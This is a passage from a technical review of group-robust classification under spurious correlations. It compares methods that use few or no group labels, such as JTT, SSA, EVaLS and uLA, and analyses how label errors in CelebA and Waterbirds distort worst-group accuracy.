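JTT can manage with far fewer labels than the standard validation sets provide. CelebA's has 19,867 images. When Liu and colleagues tuned JTT on a fifth or a tenth of them, WGA stayed at 81.1%, and with a twentieth, or 993 images, it was 82.2%. Waterbirds has only 1,199 validation images. WGA there was 84.0% with a fifth of them and 86.9% with a tenth, but fell to 76.0% with a twentieth. (The caption of their table attributes the drop to CelebA, but the figures show it on Waterbirds.)

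A twentieth of the Waterbirds validation set is about 60 images, and only about six of them belong to the smallest group. A single mistake changes that group's measured accuracy by about 17 points, which makes it hard to tell good settings from bad ones. The 993 CelebA images include only about nine blond men, so the good result there may be partly due to luck.

### Spreading a few labels over the training set

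*Spread Spurious Attribute* (Nam, Kim and colleagues, 2022) takes labels that are good enough for tuning and also uses them to train a network to predict the attribute, such as gender in CelebA. The method, SSA, gives every training image a predicted attribute, runs Group DRO on the resulting groups, and uses the true labels again for tuning.

The predictor learns from both labelled and unlabelled images. On an unlabelled image, it treats its own prediction as correct if it is confident enough:

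$$L_{\text{unlabelled}}(x)=\begin{cases}-\log \hat p(\hat a\mid x) & \text{if } \hat p(\hat a\mid x)\ge \tau_g\\[2pt] 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here *â* is the attribute value with the highest predicted probability, and τ<sub>g</sub> is the threshold for the image's apparent group, the group given by its known class and *â*.

The predictor becomes confident about common groups first, so using the same confidence threshold for every group would let those groups dominate the training images. In a test with 993 labelled CelebA images, a single threshold let through 105,154 training images, of which the predictor had labelled only 712 as blond men. SSA therefore fixes the threshold for the smallest group and raises the others until no group contributes more images than the smallest. The predictor then trained on 2,426 images, including 716 labelled as blond men. Only four of those 716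 had true labels, because SSA sets aside half the labelled images to check the predictor.

In this test, the separate thresholds raised the predictor's accuracy on blond men from 67.8% to 75.7%, but lowered it on non-blond women from 92.2% to 83.3%. The predictor might also memorise images instead of learning the attribute, so SSA divides the training set into parts and trains several predictors, each labelling only images it was not trained on.

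SSA reached a WGA of 89.8% on CelebA and 89.0% on Waterbirds using group labels for the whole validation set. In the same study, Group DRO reached 88.5% and 89.2%, but it also used group labels for the training set. With a twentieth of the validation labels, SSA still reached 86.7% and 87.1%, even though the CelebA predictor got the gender of about a quarter of the blond men wrong. On MultiNLI, SSA reached 76.5% with 4,123 group labels, compared with 76.6% for Group DRO.

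SSA's predicted labels can also be used with methods other than Group DRO. When Nam and colleagues used them in the contrastive training step of Correct-n-Contrast, worst-group accuracy was 87.6% on CelebA and 89.2% on Waterbirds, close to the 87.4% and 90.0% reached with true labels. SSA still requires knowing what the spurious attribute is and finding a few labelled examples of every group.

### Worst-off DRO: training without guessing anyone's group

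If the attribute is gender or ethnicity, predicting it may reveal something that people chose not to disclose. Lokhande, Sohn and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Group Robustness in the presence of Partial Group Labels*, therefore avoid settling on one prediction per person. Their method, worst-off DRO, considers a whole set *C* of possible group assignments and trains against the one that produces the highest loss:

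$$\min_{\theta}\;\max_{q}\;\max_{\hat g\in C}\;\sum_{j} q_j\,\frac{\sum_i \hat g_{ij}\,L_i(\theta)}{\sum_i \hat g_{ij}}$$

Here *ĝ<sub>ij</sub>* is the degree to which example *i* belongs to group *j*, and the group weights *q<sub>j</sub>* sum to one. An assignment is in *C* if it agrees with all the known group labels and gives each group roughly the right share of the data. If *C* contains the true assignment, this objective is at least as high as Group DRO's, so lowering it also limits the loss on the true worst group.

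The guarantee depends on knowing the group sizes. If *K* labelled examples are a random sample, the probability that a group's estimated share is off by more than δ is at most

$$2e^{-2K\delta^2}$$

With the 508 labels that Lokhande and colleagues used on Waterbirds, reducing this probability to 5% requires a δ of about 6 percentage points. The smallest group makes up only 1.2% of the training set, so a tolerance that wide would allow the group to be empty. The bound is pessimistic for rare groups, but these groups matter most, and the guarantee is weakest for them.

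In practice, the maximisation puts high-loss examples into small, heavily weighted groups. This resembles CVaR DRO, except that easy examples stay in the training objective.

| Method | Waterbirds, 508 labels | CelebA, 8,030 labels |
|---|---|---|
| ERM, no group labels in training | 60% | 45% |
| DRO without group labels | 65% | 39% |
| Group DRO on the labelled examples only | 44% | 40% |
| Worst-off DRO | 65% | 49% |
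| Group DRO with all training labels | 83% | 80% |

The gains in minority-group accuracy over ERM are small, and on Waterbirds a method without any group labels does equally well. Group DRO does worse than ERM when it has to discard the unlabelled examples. These figures can't be compared with SSA's, because Lokhande and colleagues shortlisted the five settings with the best overall accuracy before comparing accuracy on the minority. JTT's results show how much tuning by overall accuracy can reduce minority-group accuracy.

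### Random labels for doubtful cases

Jung, Chun and Moon (2021), in *Learning Fair Classifiers with Partially Annotated Group Labels*, predict the missing attributes only where the predictor is confident. They aim to reduce the fairness gap, the largest difference in accuracy between two attribute values within the same class. For the standard ERM model on CelebA, that gap is about 42 points, between blond women and blond men.

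Confidence-based group labelling trains an attribute classifier on the labelled examples. It uses held-out labelled examples to find the confidence threshold that best separates correct predictions from wrong ones. If the classifier's confidence on an unlabelled example is below the threshold, the example gets a random attribute, drawn in proportion to how often each value occurs in its class.

A random label in effect removes the example from the fairness calculation. For an attribute with two values, example *x* contributes to the gap in class *y* in proportion to

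$$\frac{P(a=1\mid x,y)}{P(a=1\mid y)}-\frac{P(a=0\mid x,y)}{P(a=0\mid y)}$$

If the attribute is random within the class, *x* carries no information about it. Both fractions then equal 1 and the difference is zero. The network can still learn the class from the example.

Jung and colleagues tested several ways to fill in missing group labels on UTKFace, a set of about 20,000 portraits in which the class is an age band and the attribute is ethnicity. When only 10% of the images had ethnicity labels, training on those images alone gave lower accuracy and a larger fairness gap than ordinary training on all images. Giving every unlabelled image a random ethnicity preserved accuracy but made the gap much larger than with full labels. Predicting all the missing labels worked better, and replacing only the doubtful predictions with random labels worked better still in most comparisons.

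In a further test, replacing all the attribute classifier's wrong predictions with random labels shrank the fairness gap substantially. A classifier's mistakes tend to follow a pattern, such as being more common in poorly lit images, and patterned mistakes can do more harm than random ones.

Labels from another dataset can also help. Jung and colleagues trained an ethnicity classifier on UTKFace and used it to label 73,377 images from FairFace, another collection of portraits. Adding these images raised the accuracy of a fairness-aware training method from 83.5% to 84.4% and reduced its gap from 25 to 19.5 points. But the new images also helped ordinary training, which uses no ethnicity labels, reducing its gap from 39 to 24 points.

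A large pretrained model could supply the attribute labels instead. *Class-Conditional Distribution Balancing for Group Robust Classification* argues that this requires large-scale data and works only for biases with a physical interpretation.

### Choosing a model by class accuracy

The simplest substitute for worst-group accuracy is worst-class accuracy, the model's accuracy on its worst class. In *Change is Hard*, Yang and colleagues found this criterion surprisingly effective for choosing models without group labels. Li, Liu and Hu, who developed BAM, instead choose the model with the smallest difference in validation accuracy between classes. They report little or no loss in worst-group accuracy compared with using group labels.

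Neither criterion measures accuracy on the groups directly. In the standard ERM model on CelebA, accuracy is 89.1% on blond women and 47.2% on blond men, or about 86.7% for the blond class overall. Even perfect accuracy on blond men would raise the class figure by only 3 points. Class accuracy can therefore help rule out a model that does poorly on blond people in general, but it hardly distinguishes between models that differ only on blond men. A small difference between classes can also mean that the model is equally poor on both.

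### EVaLS: inferring groups for validation

A stricter test divides each class further. Ghaznavi, Asadollahzadeh and colleagues (2024), in *Trained Models Tell Us How to Make Them Robust to Spurious Correlation*, combine this idea with last-layer retraining in a method called EVaLS:

1. Train a network by ERM and divide the validation set into two parts.
2. In the first part, find the *k* examples of each class with the highest loss and the *k* with the lowest, and refit the last layer on them.
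3. Divide the second part into two environments with EIIL, which looks for the partition that most exposes the ERM model's bias, and split each environment by class.
4. Choose *k* and the other settings by the lowest accuracy in any of these subsets.

The high-loss examples represent the minority and the low-loss ones the majority. Ghaznavi and colleagues assume that the network's scores for each group in a class follow a bell curve. They prove that some cut-offs balance the groups whenever the minority's scores vary more than the majority's. If they vary less, further conditions apply, including a large enough gap between the groups' average scores, given the minority's share of the examples. The proof doesn't show where to place the cut-offs, so EVaLS takes equal numbers of high-loss and low-loss examples and has to tune *k*.

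The lowest accuracy in these subsets cannot exceed worst-class accuracy, because a class's accuracy is a weighted average over its subsets. But the criterion is more useful than worst-class accuracy only if the environments separate the groups. To check this, Ghaznavi and colleagues compared the minority group's share of each class between the two environments. In Waterbirds, the shares differed by 16.6 percentage points in one class and 50.5 in the other. In CelebA, they differed by only 3.6 and 14.1 points.

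Selection still worked well on CelebA. Ghaznavi and colleagues tuned EVaLS with the inferred environments and, separately, with true group labels, which isolates the value of those labels.

| Model selection | CelebA | Waterbirds | UrbanCars |
|---|---|---|---|
| True group labels | 84.6 ± 1.6% | 89.4 ± 0.3% | 83.5 ± 1.7% |
| Inferred environments | 85.3 ± 0.4% | 88.4 ± 3.1% | 82.1 ± 0.9% |

Using the true labels changed the results by at most 1.4 points, although the Waterbirds result varied much more between runs without them. Ghaznavi and colleagues did not use EVaLS on MultiNLI or CivilComments because the minority shares in the two environments differed by less than 2 points on two classes of MultiNLI and the rarer class of CivilComments.

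UrbanCars, a set of car images, has more than one spurious attribute, and the group labels don't cover all of them. DFR, which fits the last layer to groups based on known attributes, reached only 79.6% on it, less than either version of EVaLS. Ghaznavi and colleagues saw the same pattern in an artificial dataset with one known and one unknown attribute. EVaLS without any group labels did best, followed by EVaLS tuned with labels for the known attribute, and then DFR. Training and tuning with labels for only some of the spurious attributes can therefore optimize for the wrong goal.

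### uLA: one biased classifier for training and validation

Tsirigotis, Monteiro and colleagues (2023), in *Group Robust Classification Without Any Group Information*, use the same proxy for training and for model selection. Their method, uLA, starts with self-supervised learning, in which a network learns from images without labels. For example, it can learn to give two altered versions of the same photograph similar features and different photographs dissimilar ones. The steps are:

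1. Train a feature extractor by self-supervised learning on the training images.
2. Keep it fixed and fit a linear classifier that predicts the class from its features. Use this biased classifier's prediction *b*(*x*) as a stand-in for the spurious attribute.
3. Estimate how often each class *y* occurs among the images with each prediction *b*.
4. Fine-tune a second network, starting from the same features, while correcting its scores for these frequencies.

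For Waterbirds, Tsirigotis and colleagues replaced the first step with a network already trained on ImageNet, to match other studies.

The second step relies on the linear classifier being too simple to memorise exceptions. On a version of Colored MNIST in which colour matches the digit in 99% of training images, a linear classifier trained to recognise the digit got 27% right on images where the two were unrelated, while one trained to recognise the colour got 96% right. Colour was far easier than shape to read from the features, so the digit classifier mostly learned colour.

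In the fourth step, the second network has scores *h*<sub>θ</sub>(*x*)<sub>y</sub>, and training uses the probabilities

$$p_\theta(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\exp\Big(h_\theta(x)_y+\eta\,\log \hat p\big(y\mid b(x)\big)\Big)$$

where η sets the strength of the correction. With η = 0, this is ordinary training.

Suppose 95% of the images that the biased classifier labels as waterbirds are waterbirds. With η = 1, the correction raises the waterbird score on these images by log(0.95/0.05) ≈ 2.9 relative to the landbird score. This already favors the right answer for a waterbird on water, so the network learns little from that image. For a landbird on water, the network has to overcome the 2.9 difference using the bird itself. At test time, uLA drops the correction and uses only the network's scores.

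The reasoning is clearest with the true attribute *a* in place of *b*. Bayes' rule gives

$$\log p(y\mid x,a)=\log p(y\mid a)+\log\frac{p(x\mid y,a)}{p(x\mid a)}$$

The first term is the spurious correlation, and the second is what the image adds. If the correction supplies the first term, the network only has to learn the second. This works if the second term does not depend on *a*.

The biased classifier also supplies a validation score. It divides the validation set by class and biased prediction, and averages the accuracy of the model *f* over all the resulting subsets. With *K* classes, the score is

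$$\text{Score}(f)=\frac{1}{K^2}\sum_{y}\sum_{b}\text{Accuracy of } f \text{ on validation examples with class } y \text{ and prediction } b$$

For CelebA and Waterbirds, Tsirigotis and colleagues chose most of uLA's settings, including when to stop training, by the lowest accuracy in any subset instead of the average. But they chose settings for the self-supervised step, such as the learning rate, by the average validation accuracy of a linear classifier, which also requires no group labels.

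The score depends on the biased classifier making mistakes. If the classifier fitted the labels perfectly, every waterbird would be in the "waterbird" subset, and the score could only measure class accuracy. Tsirigotis and colleagues checked this on Corrupted CIFAR-10, a set of small images in which the type of distortion correlates with the object. Across different settings, the validation score correlated at 0.82 with accuracy averaged over the true groups, compared with 0.69 when the biased network was an ordinary supervised one.

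uLA reached a WGA of 86.5 ± 3.7% on CelebA and 86.1 ± 1.5% on Waterbirds without group labels for training or tuning. *Boosting worst-group accuracy without group annotations*, by Bardenhagen, Tifrea and Yang, reported 78.9% and 78.5% for an earlier method that also used no group labels. Tsirigotis and colleagues list the standard ERM results of 47.2% and 72.6% as label-free too, but these come from Liu and colleagues, who tuned ERM with group labels.

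### When a group is missing altogether

Reweighting and group balancing need at least a few examples from every group. Tsirigotis and colleagues built a test in which some groups have no training examples. It uses photographs of a robot arm holding an object with one of six shapes and one of six colours. The classifier must recognise the shape, but each shape appears in only two to five of the colours during training. Every shape and every colour is equally common overall, and the test set contains all 36 combinations equally often.

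The validation set is missing the same combinations as the training set, so group labels can't help select a model that handles them. The table shows accuracy averaged over all 36 combinations. Logit correction, an earlier method, corrects scores similarly to uLA but trains the biased and final networks together.

| Method | 2 colours per shape | 3 colours | 4 colours | 5 colours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
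| Share of combinations seen in training | 33.3% | 50.0% | 66.7% | 83.3% |
| ERM | 31.9% | 47.7% | 71.9% | 83.1% |
| Group DRO, with group labels | 31.2% | 46.0% | 69.7% | 82.2% |
| JTT | 31.9% | 48.9% | 67.8% | 83.3% |
| Logit correction | 31.3% | 45.0% | 61.7% | 94.6% |
| uLA | 59.6% | 80.5% | 91.1% | 98.1% |

ERM, Group DRO and JTT score about the same as a model that classified correctly only the combinations in its training data. Full group labels don't help Group DRO, because reweighting can't make up for a group with no examples. Logit correction does better only with five colours per shape.

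uLA's large gains don't come from its correction for the spurious attribute. In a separate test with three colours per shape, the inferred attributes worked much less well than the true ones, and Tsirigotis and colleagues credit uLA's improvement over other methods to self-supervised pretraining. The other methods in the table lacked this pretraining, so the test mainly shows that better features can help with missing groups. On CelebA, pretraining made little difference with ordinary training but helped considerably when combined with the correction.

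### What more labels buy

The next table compares results by the number of group labels used. Its three parts differ in how the final classifier learns, so only figures within the same part are comparable. The label counts include labels from both the training and validation sets.

| How the classifier learns | Method | Labels, CelebA | Labels, Waterbirds | WGA, CelebA | WGA, Waterbirds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
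| Whole network, on training images | Group DRO | 182,637 | 5,994 | 88.5% | 89.2% |
| | SSA | 19,867 | 1,199 | 89.8% | 89.0% |
| | SSA | 1,987 | 119 | 90.0% | 88.9% |
| | SSA | 993 | 60 | 86.7% | 87.1% |
| | JTT | 19,867 | 1,199 | 81.1% | 86.7% |
| | JTT | 1,987 | 119 | 81.1% | 86.9% |
| | JTT | 993 | 60 | 82.2% | 76.0% |
| | JTT, tuned by average accuracy | 0 | 0 | 40.6% | 62.5% |
| Last layer, on validation images | EVaLS, tuned with true groups | Part of 19,867 | Part of 1,199 | 84.6% | 89.4% |
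| | EVaLS | 0 | 0 | 85.3% | 88.4% |
| Whole network, with corrected scores | Logit correction | 19,867 | 1,199 | 88.1% | 90.5% |
| | uLA | 0 | 0 | 86.5% | 86.1% |

The first group labels help far more than later ones. On CelebA, tuning JTT with 993 labels doubles its worst-group accuracy compared with tuning by average accuracy. Another 994 labels add about 3 points to SSA's, and the remaining 180,000 bring no measurable gain. SSA also outperforms JTT when both use the same labels, by 4.5 points on CelebA and 11 on Waterbirds with the smallest label sets.

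A good substitute for WGA can provide much of the benefit of those first labels. EVaLS loses almost nothing without them. The gap between logit correction and uLA is 1.6 points on CelebA and 4.4 on Waterbirds, although the two methods also differ in pretraining. JTT therefore collapses without group labels largely because it is tuned by average accuracy, which is a poor substitute for WGA.

Group labels are also needed to measure whether a finished model is robust, and this can take more labels than training does. If the true accuracy on blond men is 85%, an estimate from nine blond men has a standard error of about 12 percentage points. With the 182 blond men in the full validation set, the standard error is about 2.6 points. For rare groups, it helps to search for more examples instead of labelling a random sample.

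### Current practice

Several methods from 2025 and 2026, including Project-Probe-Aggregate, HSFM and ProME, still need group labels for model selection. Others from the same period do not need them, such as the cluster-based correction by Li and colleagues, the tree by Garg and colleagues and Kumar's blur test. Someone without group labels can use the latter methods as published, but would need another way to choose settings for Project-Probe-Aggregate, HSFM or ProME, and the scores reported for those three might then no longer hold.

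## How reliable are the class and attribute labels in CelebA and similar datasets?

Every worst-group accuracy (WGA) quoted so far was computed as if the recorded labels were correct. In CelebA, hair colour and gender come from the same set of annotations, and an error in either label puts an image in the wrong group.

### What is known about CelebA's labels

CelebA has 202,599 images of 10,177 people, each with 40 true-or-false attributes such as "Blond_Hair", "Male" and "No_Beard". Its creators wrote only that "a professional labeling company" annotated the images. Lokhande and colleagues describe the annotators as paid adults. In *Consistency and Accuracy of CelebA Attribute Values* (2022), Wu, Bezold and colleagues point out that the creators didn't explain the labeling procedure or estimate the labels' accuracy.

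In the first of three checks by Wu and colleagues, two people independently labelled 1,000 random CelebA images for all 40 attributes. They agreed on at least 95% of the images for only 12 attributes, and their agreement was close to chance for high cheekbones, pointy nose and oval face. This check measures how clearly defined an attribute is, not whether CelebA's own labels are right.

Second, they found 5,068 pairs of CelebA images that show the same photograph, and counted how often the two copies have different labels. Third, they took the 12 attributes with high agreement, drew at least 500 images with each recorded value, and had two people agree on the correct value.

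| Attribute | Disagreements between annotators (of 1,000) | Contradictory duplicates (of 5,068) | Wrong "true" labels | Wrong "false" labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Male | 23 | 12 | 4.2% | 0.2% |
| Blond hair | 101 | 112 | Not checked | Not checked |
| Wearing lipstick | 133 | 159 | Not checked | Not checked |
| No beard | 34 | 119 | 1.2% | 39.2% |
| Mouth slightly open | 17 | 178 | 1.6% | 20.9% |
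| Bald | 18 | 25 | 43.4% | 0.4% |
| Goatee | 16 | 79 | 57.4% | 1.0% |
| Pointy nose | 490 | 860 | Not checked | Not checked |

The best-known figure from this audit is an error rate of about 40% for images whose labels imply a beard ("no beard" is false), and the rate for goatees is higher. Wu and colleagues suspect that short stubble, vague definitions and cropping explain many of the errors. They judged cropped faces, while the original annotators may have seen the whole picture, including a necklace or tie that the crop removes.

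Gender is one of the most reliable labels, and blond hair is less reliable. Wu and colleagues didn't measure the accuracy of the blond label because the annotators agreed on only 89.9% of the images, but duplicate images give some indication of it. Of the 1,606 duplicates labelled blond, 112 (7%) have a copy labelled not blond. Of the 4,488 labelled male, only 12 (0.3%) have a copy labelled not male.

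The two results for gender are hard to reconcile. If 4.2% of "male" labels were wrong and the errors on the two copies were independent, about 180 pairs would have contradictory labels, but only 12 do. Perhaps both copies of a face tend to get the same wrong label, in which case duplicates reveal only a small part of the errors. The auditors may also have misjudged some cropped faces.

Liu and Guo (2018), in *Attributes in Multiple Facial Images*, compared the labels of different pictures of the same person in the CelebA test set. By their measure, an average of 0.6% of a person's pictures have a different gender label from most pictures of that person, and 6.8% have a different label for blond hair. Many of the hair differences may be real, because people dye their hair. Some of the gender differences may come from pictures filed under the wrong person, another known fault of CelebA.

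### Errors that a test score hides

Wu and colleagues also corrected one attribute, "mouth slightly open", by relabelling about 30% of the dataset by hand and using classifiers to help with the rest. The share of images labelled as having an open mouth rose from 48.3% to 63.4%. They then trained the same network on the old labels and on the new ones.

| Training labels | Test labels | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
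| Original | Original | 94.1% |
| Original | Corrected | 85.9% |
| Corrected | Corrected | 95.5% |

The network trained on the original labels had learned some of the annotators' mistakes, and repeating them raised its accuracy on the original test set. High accuracy on CelebA is therefore weak evidence that its labels are right.

The claim that about 15% of CelebA's images have a wrong tag comes from a second audit, in *Identifying Incorrect Annotations in Multi-Label Classification Data* (Thyagarajan, Snorrason and colleagues, 2022). The paper is about automated error detection, but this figure comes from a manual check of 100 random images, 15 of which had an error. With such a small sample, the true share could plausibly be from about 9% to 23%.

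The detector trains a network on part of the data and looks for held-out images whose recorded tags the network gives a low probability. Thyagarajan and colleagues found errors in 67 of the 100 images it ranked most likely to be mislabeled, about 4.5 times the rate in the random sample.

They considered only a few tags, mainly necklaces, neckties, eyeglasses, beards and smiles, and counted an image as mislabeled if any of these tags was wrong. They did not include blond hair or gender. They don't break the 15% down by tag, but they single out "no beard", which is often missing from images of people without beards. Wu and colleagues measured this same error at 39.2%.

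### One column, two roles

CelebA annotations have different roles in different studies. In the usual benchmark, hair colour is the class and gender is the spurious attribute. Delzer and Bender (2026) use the same setup in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, and note that the labels are inconsistent and partly inaccurate. *Men Also Do Laundry* (2022), a study of how models exaggerate correlations in their training data, reverses the roles. It groups people by hair colour, including blond, and uses "Male" as one of the 23 attributes to predict.

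"No beard" has also been used both as a class and as a spurious attribute. Thyagarajan and colleagues trained a classifier to predict it, while *Out of Spuriousity* (Le, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2024) uses it as a spurious attribute for blond hair. The smallest group in that paper's training data is 243 blond people labeled as having a beard. If 39.2% of those beard labels are wrong, about 95 of the 243 have no beard. The true number could be higher, because most blond people in CelebA are women.

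Stromberg and colleagues write that class and attribute labels are "frequently interchanged" in CelebA, meaning that researchers deliberately use the same column sometimes as the class and sometimes as the attribute that defines groups. Changing the column's role doesn't make its labels more accurate, so we should expect errors found in class labels to appear in group labels too.

Stromberg and colleagues suggest that attribute labels are probably about as noisy as class labels, but they did not measure this. They cite error rates of up to 40% for class labels, a figure that comes from research by Wei and colleagues on human annotation of image classes and is unrelated to the 40% for beards in CelebA. The CelebA audit supports the general argument but not a shared error rate, since the error rates for gender and goatees differ by a factor of more than ten.

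### Why a small error rate can spoil a small group

Even when an attribute label is mostly correct, it can define a group in which many members are mislabeled. Suppose every gender label in the CelebA training set is correct, and we flip a random 5% of them. About 1,144 of the 22,880 blond women would be relabeled as men, and about 1,318 of the 1,387 blond men would keep the right label. The group recorded as blond men would then have about 2,462 members, 46% of them women, while only 0.3% of the recorded blond women would be men.

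In general, if a fraction *e* of attribute labels is wrong, and a class has *N* examples in its large group and *n* in its small one, the share of wrong members in the small group is

$$\frac{eN}{eN+(1-e)n}$$

For blond women and men, *N* is 16.5 times *n*, which gives the following shares:

| Wrong gender labels | Women among recorded blond men |
|---|---|
| 1% | 14% |
| 2% | 25% |
| 5% | 46% |
| 10% | 65% |

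The same arithmetic helps explain why so many "bald" labels are wrong. Only about 3% of the duplicate images have this label, so mislabeling 1.3% of the people who aren't bald would make 43% of the "bald" labels wrong.

CelebA's training set labels 68,261 images as male, and 1,387 of those as blond. If 4.2% of the images labeled male actually show women, and 24% of those women are blond, like the women in CelebA generally, then about 690 of the 1,387 images labeled as blond men, or half, show women.

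That estimate is probably too high. The 4.2% comes from only 21 errors in a sample of 500, and women whom annotators mistake for men may be blond less often than other women. Test results also suggest a lower number. In *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026), a comparison of robust training methods, one model classified 70.7% of the blond women correctly but only 20.6% of the recorded blond men. If the model was as accurate on blond women mislabelled as men as on other blond women, the mislabelled women could make up at most 29% of the recorded blond men. None of these studies checked the 1,387 images of recorded blond men directly, though this would not take long.

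Errors in hair colour can also put the wrong people in the blond men group. If annotators had marked 1% of the non-blond men as blond, 669 of the group's 1,387 images would show non-blond men. That rate is plausible, since about 2% of the duplicate pairs have different labels for blond hair. These men would have the right attribute but the wrong class, so a training method that gives the group extra weight would teach the model that some non-blond hair is blond.

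### What label errors do to worst-group accuracy

The CelebA test set contains only 180 images labeled as blond men, by Chakraborty and colleagues' count. When blond men are the worst group, each of these images accounts for 0.56 points of WGA. The CelebA scores of Correct-n-Contrast, XRM, ProME and GIC range from 88.8% to 89.4%, a difference of about one image.

Wrong class labels limit how high an accurate classifier can score. If ten of the 180 men labeled blond aren't blond, a classifier that judges every image correctly gets only 94.4% on this group, while one that has learned the annotators' habits could score higher.

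Wrong attribute labels can instead make a biased model look better. Suppose again that 5% of gender labels are wrong, this time in the test set. The recorded blond men would then be 171 men and 124 women. The standard model of Liu and colleagues classifies 47.2% of blond men and 89.1% of blond women correctly, so its accuracy on this mixed group would be about

$$\frac{171\times 47.2\%+124\times 89.1\%}{295}\approx 65\%$$

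Its worst-group accuracy would rise by 18 points without any change to the model. A model that is equally accurate on blond men and blond women would gain nothing, so errors of this kind shrink the measured advantage of robust training.

The validation set has nearly the same number of blond men, 182, so errors there affect the choice of settings in the same way. Delzer and Bender found that model selection is already unreliable when the validation set has very few minority examples.

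### Waterbirds and Colored MNIST

The attribute labels in Waterbirds should be reliable, because its creators chose the backgrounds themselves. Errors are likely only when a background photograph doesn't show what it should, such as a lake scene that is mostly forest.

The class labels in Waterbirds are less reliable. *Peel, Don't Whack* reports that the script that built the dataset looks for the names of waterbirds anywhere in a species name, and therefore counts the Western Meadowlark and the Western Wood-Pewee as waterbirds. Both are songbirds, probably mislabeled because "Western" contains "tern". The Eastern Towhee seems to have been mislabeled in the same way. All three are still marked "water" in a species list in *Diagnosing and Mitigating Evidence Misgrounding in Multimodal Knowledge Editing* (October 2026). Asgari Taghanaki, Khani and colleagues (2022), in *MaskTune*, also noticed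 landbirds with waterbird labels, and released a corrected version of the dataset.

The source collection has about 59 pictures per species, so three mislabelled species would make up around 6% of the training images labelled "waterbird". That would be three or four of the 56 images in the smallest group, waterbirds on land. The errors are the same in the training and test sets, so a network can learn them as exceptions. A network that doesn't would lose up to about 6 percentage points on waterbirds, which matters when the best methods score 92% to 94%.

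Some birds in the collection are also labeled as the wrong species. *Facing the Hard Problems in FGVC* (2020) reports that an earlier audit put these errors at about 4% of the labels. Most probably don't affect Waterbirds, because a gull labeled as the wrong kind of gull still counts as a waterbird.

The original Colored MNIST has exact colour labels, but a quarter of its class labels are deliberately wrong. If the test labels are equally noisy, a model that relies on shape can score only about 75%. Stromberg and colleagues report 94% on a dataset also called Colored MNIST, so their version must have cleaner test labels.

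### Do errors distort results more for minorities?

Adebayo, Hall and colleagues (2023) provide direct evidence in *Quantifying and Mitigating the Impact of Label Errors on Model Disparity Metrics*. They mainly studied calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. A well-calibrated model that is 80% confident about each of 100 cases should be right on about 80 of them. They compared the largest and smallest demographic groups in datasets including CivilComments, census records and credit data.

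The first experiment kept a trained model fixed and flipped up to 30% of the test labels at random. In every dataset, the calibration error changed by a larger percentage for the minority group than for the majority group. On one income-prediction task, flipping 10% of the labels changed the measured error by at least 20%.

In the second experiment, Adebayo and colleagues flipped training labels and kept the test set clean. Minority groups were again more sensitive, and flipping 5% of the labels was enough to cause significant changes. They suggest that a large group still has enough correct examples to learn from, while a small one may not. Networks with many parameters were less sensitive than smaller models.

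Training methods designed for noisy labels mainly protected the majority group. On a modified set of small photographs in which the minority group made up 30% of the images, calibration for the majority hardly changed until more than a quarter of the labels were wrong, while calibration for the minority got worse even when few labels were wrong.

These results don't translate directly into WGA. For accuracy, random flips in the test labels have the same average effect on a large group and a small one if the model is equally accurate on both. If its true accuracy is *a* and a fraction *e* of the class labels is flipped, the expected measured accuracy is

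$$a(1-e)+(1-a)e$$

which doesn't depend on the size of the group. With *a* = 90% and *e* = 5%, it is 86% either way, but the result for a small group varies more by chance. Adebayo and colleagues also left the group labels intact, so their experiments don't include the movement of examples from large groups into small ones.

Real errors are rarely spread so evenly. Jo, Kim and colleagues (2026) found in *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* that wrong class labels concentrated in minority groups can lower WGA considerably even when the overall error rate is moderate. CelebA's errors are also uneven, at least between the two values of an attribute. A "male" label is more than 20 times as likely to be wrong as a "not male" label, and blond women mislabelled as male are all counted in the smallest group, blond men.

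## When attribute labels are noisy, is it better to ignore them?

If 5% of CelebA's gender labels were wrong, nearly half of the people recorded as blond men could be women. A method that balances the recorded groups would give much of its extra weight to the wrong people. RAD-UW instead treats the examples that a heavily penalised classifier gets wrong as the minority. It doesn't use gender labels in training, so errors in them can't affect that step. Stromberg and colleagues conclude, in a paper that also appeared as *For Robust Worst-Group Accuracy, Ignore Group Annotations* (2024), that the safest course when attribute labels may be noisy is to train without them.

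Their experiments support ignoring the attribute labels when about 10% or more of them are wrong and the minority groups are small. At 5% noise, using the labels was still slightly better on every dataset where correct labels had helped.

### How noise undoes the balancing

Stromberg and colleagues' theory covers a linear last layer fitted to fixed features by minimising the squared loss on unlimited data. They assume that each group's features are spread symmetrically around the group's mean, with the same covariance in all four groups. They also assume that, once the features are rescaled to have equal spread in every direction, the four group means form a rectangle, with the class changing along one side and the attribute along the other. The two classes are equally common, and so are the two minority groups.

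The noise is symmetric: each attribute label is wrong with probability *p*. Under these assumptions, upweighting and downsampling produce the same classifier, and

$$\text{WGA}_{\text{ERM}}\;\le\;\text{WGA}_{\text{downsampling}}(p)=\text{WGA}_{\text{upweighting}}(p)\qquad\text{for } 0\le p\le \tfrac12$$

WGA falls steadily as *p* grows and matches ERM's at *p* = 1/2, where the labels carry no information about the attribute. ERM's WGA is the same at every *p* because ERM never uses the labels.

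The decline occurs because balancing with noisy labels leaves the minority groups underrepresented. In a dataset of 1,000 examples with two classes of 500, each class might have 480 majority examples and 20 minority examples. At 5% noise, one minority example in each class is labeled as majority, and 24 majority examples are labeled as minority. The recorded minority group then has 43 examples, of which only 19 belong there. Downsampling keeps these 43 and draws 43 from the recorded majority, which contains almost no true minority examples. About 19 of the 86 examples left in the class are therefore true minority examples. Each minority group makes up about 11% of the balanced dataset, compared with 25% if the labels were correct.

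In general, if each minority group has a true share π of the data, its share after balancing is

$$\pi_{\text{balanced}}=\frac14\left[\frac{(1-p)\,\pi}{(1-p)\,\pi+p\left(\frac12-\pi\right)}+\frac{p\,\pi}{p\,\pi+(1-p)\left(\frac12-\pi\right)}\right]$$

The two fractions are the shares of true minority examples in the recorded minority and the recorded majority. The factor of 1/4 appears because balancing gives each recorded group a quarter of the total weight.

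The proof also gives the resulting accuracy. Let *D* be the distance between the class means and *A* the distance between the attribute means, both in standard deviations. Then

$$\text{WGA}=\Phi\!\left(\frac{D^2-cA^2}{2\sqrt{D^2+c^2A^2}}\right),\qquad c=\frac{1-4\pi_{\text{balanced}}}{1+2\pi_{\text{balanced}}\,(1-2\pi_{\text{balanced}})\,A^2}$$

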